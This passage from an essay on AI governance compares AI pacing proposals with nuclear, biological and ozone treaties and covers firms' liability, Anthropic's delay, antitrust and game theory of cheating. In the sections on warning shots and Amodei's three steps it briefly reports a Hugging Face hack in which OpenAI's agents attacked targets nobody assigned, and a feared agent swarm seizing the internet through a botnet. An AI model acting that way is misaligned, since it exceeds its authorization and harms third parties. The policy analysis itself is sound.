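Kennedy also had to make concessions to win support at home. He promised his military chiefs an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, so the treaty did not slow the development of weapons, though it greatly reduced fallout. Kimball and Boese add that it weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. Negotiators finished a comprehensive treaty only in 1996, and it has still not entered into force. A limit on the most visible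 AI work could have a similar effect. If governments capped large training runs and celebrated the cap, companies could shift their effort to better algorithms while the public lost interest.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to prevent this. It allows the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their arsenals, while all other members promise never to acquire one. In return, the others may share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

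Many countries benefited more from security than from reactors. A government that gave up the bomb could expect its neighbours to do the same, and American allies such as West Germany and Japan already had US protection. Members without nuclear weapons also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is not the only reason, since many members never wanted the bomb and the United States pressed several allies not to build one. The bargain also did not work for everyone. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

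The treaty's unequal terms still cause trouble. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the May 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had failed over other regional disputes. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing disagreement over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three main elements of the original exchange.

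Countries that are behind in AI could make a similar bargain, agreeing not to build dangerous systems in return for access to safe ones and some protection against the leaders. The bargain is less useful as a model for restraining the leaders themselves, because in 1968 the strongest countries kept their own nuclear weapons and mostly asked countries without them not to acquire any. To reduce the danger of losing control of frontier AI, the United States and China would have to limit their own most advanced work. China would also have reason to resist a deal that made the American lead permanent, much as India refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

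### The Biological Weapons Convention

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both superpowers possessed advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States gave up little because it had a large nuclear arsenal.

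The United States may also have hoped to discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons. Secret American trials had shown that these weapons could kill huge numbers of people. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that US planners feared poorer countries would use them as a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons, so Nixon had reason to imply that they were not worth having. The article also points to criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam. A strong country can want a ban because a cheap weapon would help weaker countries most. The same motive could support a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei has proposed as a first step.

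States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids developing and producing biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built a huge secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across three ministries and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russian and American researchers later traced the outbreak to a military laboratory (*Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, The Moscow Times).

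Outsiders remained unsure even after a fatal leak. The first major defector from the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in October 1989, 17 years after the signing. He had directed one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

Before the convention, US intelligence had spread false information about American biological weapons. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas thought this might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises their book. But after interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Either way, the lack of inspections also hurt honest parties, because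 the United States had no reliable way to prove that it had stopped.

### Does it take a disaster first?

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues draw on earlier emergencies to argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. They expect AI cooperation to wait for a crisis. They find that a crisis is more likely to produce effective rules if people see it as a shared problem, someone's authority to act is accepted, institutions for cooperation already exist, and the main parties' incentives align. Past warning events have had very different results.

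| Event | International response |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews, no new treaty |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Stronger international health regulations in 2005 |
| Global financial crisis, 2007–08 | New capital standards for banks and a board to monitor financial risks |
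| Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 | A non-binding action plan |
| Ebola outbreak in West Africa, 2014 | Calls for reform, no new binding agreement |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States or strong enforcement |

The scale of the harm does not explain these differences. Fukushima had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and COVID-19 killed far more people than either. But Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and scientists could trace it to a single reactor. Governments also had the IAEA, which could draft a treaty quickly and already had the Soviet Union as a member. The United States and China argued about where the COVID-19 virus had come from.

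The first international agreements after Chernobyl were also modest. Two conventions in 1986 required countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and to help in an emergency. They did not limit reactors, and a binding treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles the first of those conventions but is less detailed.

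An AI disaster might be harder to use to build support for limits. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay by supporters of a halt to frontier development, argues that the event must be early and sudden, and that people must blame AI for it and want less AI as a result. An engineered pandemic could fail the last two conditions, because investigators might never learn that AI had helped to create the pathogen, and doctors would want AI to help develop a vaccine. After a large cyberattack, governments might buy more AI for defence.

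The essay concludes that nobody should wait for such an event, which suits a policy its writers already favour. But the hack of Hugging Face gives this conclusion some support, since OpenAI's agents were clearly responsible and no limits followed.

States do not always need a disaster before they accept limits. The ozone hole was a scientific discovery, and no biological attack prompted Nixon's decision. Governments also banned military bases in Antarctica in 1959 and nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 before either had caused a catastrophe. Those limits were relatively easy to accept because few people yet depended on the forbidden activities. Wilkinson and colleagues' three case studies are all crises, so they can show how crises lead to rules but not how often states make rules without one. They recommend that governments draft agreements in advance, because the political opportunity after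 a crisis soon passes.

### Why AI is a harder case

CFCs were profitable, but companies could replace them, and consumers hardly noticed. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that offers the same economic and military benefits without the danger. The chemistry of CFCs also stayed the same while diplomats negotiated. In London in 1990, governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol to require a complete phase-out without redefining the problem. An AI agreement might need new definitions within months as algorithms improve.

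The evidence of danger also differs. By 1963 people had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and by 1987 scientists could measure the loss of ozone, but there is no comparable event or measurement for AI.

The sample of past agreements is also biased because it includes only those that governments signed. It leaves out failures such as the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, but their count does not show how many proposals never became agreements.

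Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They infer that verified agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. That is plausible, but the pattern could also reflect the end of the Cold War, when both sides wanted to reduce arsenals they no longer needed. In either case, successes from the 1990s may make agreement look easier than it is now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

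Researchers also have many precedents to choose from. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that borrow from the IAEA, climate science panels, aviation rules and arms control. Critics of the IAEA model point to the agency's past difficulties with enforcement. Advocates can usually find a precedent that supports the design they prefer, so it is safer to look for conditions that appear in several dissimilar cases.

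### Conditions that recur, and exceptions

Powerful states most consistently accepted limits that let them keep what they valued most. Americans kept their refrigerators under the Montreal Protocol. The United States could still test nuclear weapons underground under the Partial Test Ban, and it kept its nuclear arsenal when it gave up biological weapons and when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kyoto would have required a much larger sacrifice, and the Senate would not accept it. This pattern is discouraging for a long halt to frontier AI, but less so for narrow bans on uses that no government needs.

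It also helped when states could observe what they had limited, and when those with less to gain received something in return. Neither condition was enough. The Biological Weapons Convention required little sacrifice from a nuclear superpower, yet the Soviet Union violated it on a vast scale.

Some agreements also went ahead without the largest powers, as Kyoto did without the United States. In 2007 a group of governments, frustrated by vetoes in existing talks, began separate negotiations to ban cluster munitions, using a deadline and majority voting. Wan and colleagues report that 111 states signed the resulting treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. They suggest the same approach for autonomous weapons, because a ban can damage the reputation even of countries that reject it. A similar coalition could set standards for AI, though they would not bind American or Chinese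 laboratories.

A few governments did give up something they valued. South Africa dismantled six finished nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. By then the Cold War was ending, and the country's white minority government expected to lose power. The US-Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles is the best precedent for rivals giving up weapons they valued and verifying that the other side did the same, and no disaster had forced them to sign it. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

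## Why would a firm accept limits, or ask for them?

The governments that signed the nuclear treaties owned the weapons they gave up. Private companies own most frontier AI models, so a government that agrees to limit them has to restrain businesses it doesn't own. In earlier negotiations over chemicals and microbes, industry support made treaties much easier to conclude, and industry opposition helped defeat one. Several AI companies asked for limits in 2026, even though they have strong reasons to resist them.

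### A company can lose only what it owns

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Suppose one of its models then caused a disaster that cost $35 trillion, somewhat more than a quarter of the world's annual output. Victims could sue the company into bankruptcy, but its shareholders would lose at most $1.75 trillion, a twentieth of the harm. Limited liability protects everything else they own, so other people would bear the remaining $33.25 trillion.

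The table shows what cutting the probability of a disaster by 1 in 1,000 would be worth if courts made the company pay for as much of the harm as it could afford.

| Harm from the disaster | Value of the cut to the world | Value of the cut to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1.75 trillion | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion |
| $35 trillion | $35 billion | $1.75 billion |
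| $350 trillion | $350 billion | $1.75 billion |

If a safety measure costs $10 billion and cuts the probability of the $35 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000, the world gains $25 billion on balance, but the shareholders lose $8.25 billion. A company that cared only about its shareholders would turn the measure down. To break even, the measure would have to cut the probability by at least 1 in 3,500 for the world as a whole, but by at least 1 in 175 for the shareholders.

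The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". People and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to be careful. The shortfall grows with the possible harm, so liability works worst for catastrophes.

Victims would probably recover much less than a twentieth. Anthropic's market value depends largely on expected future profits, and most of it would vanish after a disaster. A start-up with a few million dollars has even less to lose.

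Firms with limited liability still have some selfish reasons to be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of losing their own profits is enough to make firms slow down if the hazard is high. Large pension funds own shares in the whole economy, so they would lose far more in a disaster than their stake in one AI company. Executives and employees could also die in it.

### Liability and insurance

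Compulsory insurance can make a company pay for a danger in advance, because insurers charge more for risky conduct and can require precautions. But no insurer could cover a loss of $35 trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, had less than $1 trillion of capital combined in 2025.

American companies faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1950s, when they were unwilling to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped their liability. A company may accept strict rules in return for such a cap, but the cap also gives it less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

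Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a different remedy, in which courts would award extra damages after a smaller accident if the same conduct could easily have caused a catastrophe that nobody could have paid for. The hack of Hugging Face did little economic damage, but under such a rule OpenAI might have had to pay for the larger danger as well. Judges would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

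Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

### What a company can gain from limits

A limit costs a company much less if its rivals have to obey it too. If one company delays a model by six weeks, customers may switch to a competitor, but if every company delays, each can keep roughly its share of the market. A company may therefore sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone.

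Companies may also accept a moderate rule to avoid a harsher or less predictable one. In June 2026, the Trump administration's proposal to vet AI models left some in the industry wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules the same month, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan would write some recent and pending state laws into federal law, which would spare OpenAI from following many different sets of rules.

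AI researchers have influence over firms because they are scarce and can easily change employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when a recruit has chosen Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure.

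Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

Finally, rules can keep new competitors out. A testing programme that costs $50 million a year is a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

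### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and at first fought regulation. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health, but it disputed the existing evidence. American producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance in 1980 to resist further controls. In September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol, the alliance and DuPont announced their support for international limits.

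By then the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and a lawsuit by environmentalists had forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to set a deadline for deciding on new rules. American companies had lost most of their spray-can business at home in 1978, while their European rivals had kept theirs. Unlike another American law, a treaty would also restrain those rivals.

DuPont could also hope to profit from limits on CFCs. It was well placed to develop substitutes, but they would be more expensive, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal and cheap. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that this opportunity shaped the company's strategy. DuPont also had little to lose, since CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

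Evidence of harm, and not only profit, can lead a firm to accept limits. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the science did not justify a drastic cut in CFCs. Less than two weeks later, an international scientific panel reported that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere too, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont already had the chance to sell substitutes when its chairman wrote, so the new evidence probably changed its decision.

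### Why chemical companies welcomed inspectors and drug companies did not

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into civilian factories. American chemical companies, together with the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, had lobbied against an earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbade the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

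The American chemical industry's main association advised the negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, helped with trial inspections and urged the Senate to ratify the treaty. Few of its members earned anything from chemical weapons, and Iraq's use of them in the 1980s had embarrassed the Western companies that sold it ingredients and equipment. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

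Between 1995 and 2001, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none. American drug companies opposed routine visits because they feared that an inspector who took samples could carry away a valuable microbe strain or a production secret. They would not have lost an export market by staying outside the new protocol.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. The drug companies' opposition was therefore only one reason the draft failed, and the government might have rejected it even with their support.

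The table rates how much each motive seems to have mattered. The ratings are judgements, since companies rarely put their whole reasoning on record.

| Motive for accepting limits | CFC producers | Chemical companies, 1993 convention | Drug companies, biological inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules would bind rivals too | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Liability or insurance | No clear role | No clear role | No clear role |
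| Staff or public pressure | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Fear of a worse alternative | Strong | Strong, because of lost exports | Weak |
| Protection from new competitors | Some, through substitutes | Weak | None |
| Position | Support from 1986 | Support | Opposition to routine visits |

An AI model's weights fit in a computer file, and a thief who copied them would have most of the product. AI companies would therefore object to inspections that expose weights, for the same reason drug companies object to sampling in their factories. Unlike the chemical companies, AI companies would also be limiting their main business.

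### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

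By the spring of 2025, only twelve of the twenty had published a framework, and Zhipu was not among them. Researchers led by Lily Stelling later scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8% and 35% of the available marks. Google had published a framework, but in August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full safety information. Google denied the accusation.

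Companies also left themselves room to respond to competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its own safeguards fell short. One of its founders said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

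These companies kept the easy part of the Seoul promise, publishing a document, more reliably than the harder part, as one would expect of firms that fear falling behind each other. The summit had no inspectors or penalties, and each company could define intolerable risk for itself.

### The employees' statement

The people who signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* would suffer in a catastrophe, but their employers would lose business by slowing down. Their number has since grown from 1,171 to 1,386, and they include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. With so many senior signatories, the statement is hard to dismiss as a protest by junior staff.

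The signatories addressed their request to the US government and did not ask their own employers to slow down, so the companies would have to give up little. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

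Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours, according to Fortune (2026). Some people in the industry thought it led directly to training pauses at both companies. That is hard to establish because security incidents involving their AI agents had given them another reason to pause. Fortune observed that the companies seemed to be competing to show the most concern for safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

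### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had accelerated since the summer. The second was that in the attack on Hugging Face, many agents had worked together against targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

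He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of its employees.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

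Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, though he did not propose to stop training models. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He wrote that a coordinated strategy could provide the extra time without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. That would be true only if rivals outside the coordination remained behind.

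Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Its embedded evaluators are supposed to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. They had begun work by the end of November. Amodei reports that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry.

He compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there and the government can impose large fines, while evaluators who depend on a company's permission lack that power. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators, because if AI companies pay far more, good evaluators will soon want jobs at the companies they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Arthur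 Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators, which would address part of this criticism. The proposal leaves open who would pay the evaluators or protect their independence. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end the arrangement, although doing so publicly would damage its reputation with the staff and customers it tries to attract.

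### Six weeks' delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had pushed back pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

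*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial." He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause and keeps producing improvements that the company can use later.

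Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this as AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it recurs each time a new model could speed up work on the next one.

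*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its estimate does not independently confirm Lifland's.

The commercial loss may be much larger than the safety gain, if that gain is measured in days of delay. A company that releases a better model six weeks late could lose six weeks of sales, plus any customers who leave in the meantime. But a few days' delay isn't the whole benefit, because the staff who moved to alignment may make the next model safer. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property as well as the public, so part of the delay could make sense even for a company that cared only about profit.

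### Do limits protect the companies that ask for them?

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but describes his plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic already does much of the testing that it wants the law to require of everyone. It was also ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for pacing, and Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares. Amodei's support for American export controls could also be self-interested, because they hold back Chinese competitors.

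Some of Amodei's proposals are harder to explain this way. He wants the government to be able to block a company's internal training as well as its releases, and a company at the frontier would be among the first affected. He would let American states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would be more likely to ask for a single lenient federal law and immunity from lawsuits. He has also repeatedly argued for lighter rules on smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare notes in an analysis of his writing.

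That exemption would help most start-ups, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would become subject to the full rules just as it became a serious competitor. There is a safety case for this, because a thinly financed company has less to lose from a disaster than a leading company with equally dangerous models. The same rule can protect the public and enrich the leading companies, as the ozone treaty protected the public and enriched DuPont.

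Trump has made nearly the opposite charge, asking why industry leaders would want regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." The two criticisms can't both be true of the same rule, and which is closer to the truth depends on how strict the rule is and whom it covers. For example, a licence that incumbents get automatically would protect them, but a cap that stops the leader while others catch up would not.

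### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an agreement to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite the July employees' statement as an early sign of coordination.

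The plaintiffs argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money. They do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their case depends on an agreement between competitors, and public statements of support may not amount to one.

The legal danger is real even if this suit fails. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to let the society replace competition with its own judgement about safety. In June, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

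Companies can therefore legally slow down alone, which hurts them most, but they risk legal action if they agree to slow down together. Sharing a method for testing models carries less legal risk than agreeing on a release date. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, according to a summary of Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

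### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to put such an exemption into a defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

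The administration has also been hostile. It called the request "moat-digging" (an attempt to keep competitors out), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the conversations Amodei mentioned in September. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

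Antitrust specialists mostly oppose a formal exemption for other reasons. The most common view among those who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that existing law can permit genuine safety cooperation, but guidance from the authorities would help. A company could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that Congress would write a rule that technology would soon make obsolete.

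A review letter would suit an exchange of test results better than a pause in training. It states the department's present intentions, which officials can change, and it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Companies might reasonably hesitate to stop training on that basis.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for stopping work when a model shows dangerous capabilities, sets out four arrangements:

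- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if one fails.
- The law requires developers to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

An agreement among developers is the most exposed to an antitrust suit, and the auditor's version also depends on such an agreement. A legal requirement largely avoids this risk because each company is obeying the government. It also binds companies that would never have agreed. The plaintiffs in California and the companies they are suing could both accept such a law, but Congress would have to pass it.

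### From company pledges to agreements between states

A treaty can provide the same legal cover internationally. Companies let inspectors in under the Chemical Weapons Convention because their governments had joined it and passed laws to carry it out. If the United States and China both agreed to limit AI training, an American company that complied would be obeying American law, and its Chinese competitor would face a similar duty.

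Voluntary pledges can give legislators something to copy into law. In 2024, the Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to do so. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry association. Diplomats could compare the two sets of promises and start with whatever they share, though similarly worded promises can involve very different tests.

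Company practice can also show that a rule is workable. The trial inspections of chemical plants gave negotiators evidence about what inspectors needed to see and how they could protect trade secrets. Embedded evaluators could provide similar evidence for AI if they report publicly on what they could and could not check. Their experience will be less useful for an agreement with China if they are all Americans chosen by the company, because Beijing would have no reason to trust their findings.

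Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much companies can achieve before states act. He reads the November essay as implying that a slowdown at home could make the risks very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But if the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, American companies could not take the extra year or two he wants without losing it, unless China also slowed down or export controls held China back.

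## Why might a party sign and then break its word?

The United States and China would both have to keep an agreement for it to give American companies the extra time that Amodei wants. For as long as the agreement lasted, each government would have to consider whether it could do better by cheating. A government that signed in good faith might find a few years later that cheating had become the better option.

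### When cheating pays

Suppose two countries decide each year whether to hold back or race. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they played for only one year, both would race.

If the countries face the same choice every year, cheating now can lower a country's later payoffs. Suppose each country will hold back until the other cheats, then race forever. A cheater gains 2 in the first year (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). If a country values a payoff at *v* times the same payoff a year earlier, the later losses add up to 2*v* ÷ (1 − *v*). These losses equal or exceed the gain when *v* is at least 0.5, so a country that values next year at least half as much as this year keeps its word.

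This threat works only if the victim can still retaliate. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) notes that it can fail when one act of cheating shifts power permanently, as when a faction in a civil war seizes the state and crushes its opponents. Breakout in AI could have the same effect. Let *w* be the probability that cheating wins for good, which gives the cheater 5 every year. If cheating doesn't win for good, both sides race, as before. The weight a country must give to next year rises to 0.5 ÷ (1 − *w*). If *w* is one-quarter, the country needs a weight of 0.67. If *w* is one-half, it needs a weight of 1, and no amount of patience is enough, because cheating then averages 3 a year after the first year, the same as restraint, and the cheater has also gained an extra 2 in the first year.

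A shared risk of disaster changes this, because a country that cheats may lose its own future too. Suppose cheating carries some chance of a disaster at the end of the first year, after which neither country gets anything. The table shows how much weight a country must then give to next year to keep its word.

| Chance that cheating wins for good | No risk of disaster | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
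| None | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| One-quarter | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| One-half | No weight is enough | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Three-quarters | No weight is enough | No weight is enough | 0.91 |

The risk of catastrophe makes the most difference where cheating is most tempting. A 10% risk is enough to deter a patient country with an even chance of winning permanently, but not one with a three-quarters chance. A country that regards extinction as much worse than getting nothing would be deterred by a lower risk. These decisions depend on the country's own estimate of the risk, which may be far from the true one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could enforce an agreement's rules, identifies the most worrying case as a party that risks catastrophe in a gamble for a decisive advantage.

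If both sides think the risk is low enough, they may have no reason to make an agreement in the first place. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, two players who both chose unsafe development earned twice as much per round as two who both chose safety. Mutual safety paid better overall only when the maximum risk of a setback was above about 13%.

The incentive to cheat also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) compares two versions of a game about AI that improves itself. If each racer adds its own risk and that risk is high enough, each does better by refraining, no matter what the other does. If one racer already creates all the danger, the other may as well join in and get the benefits. In that case, a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too.

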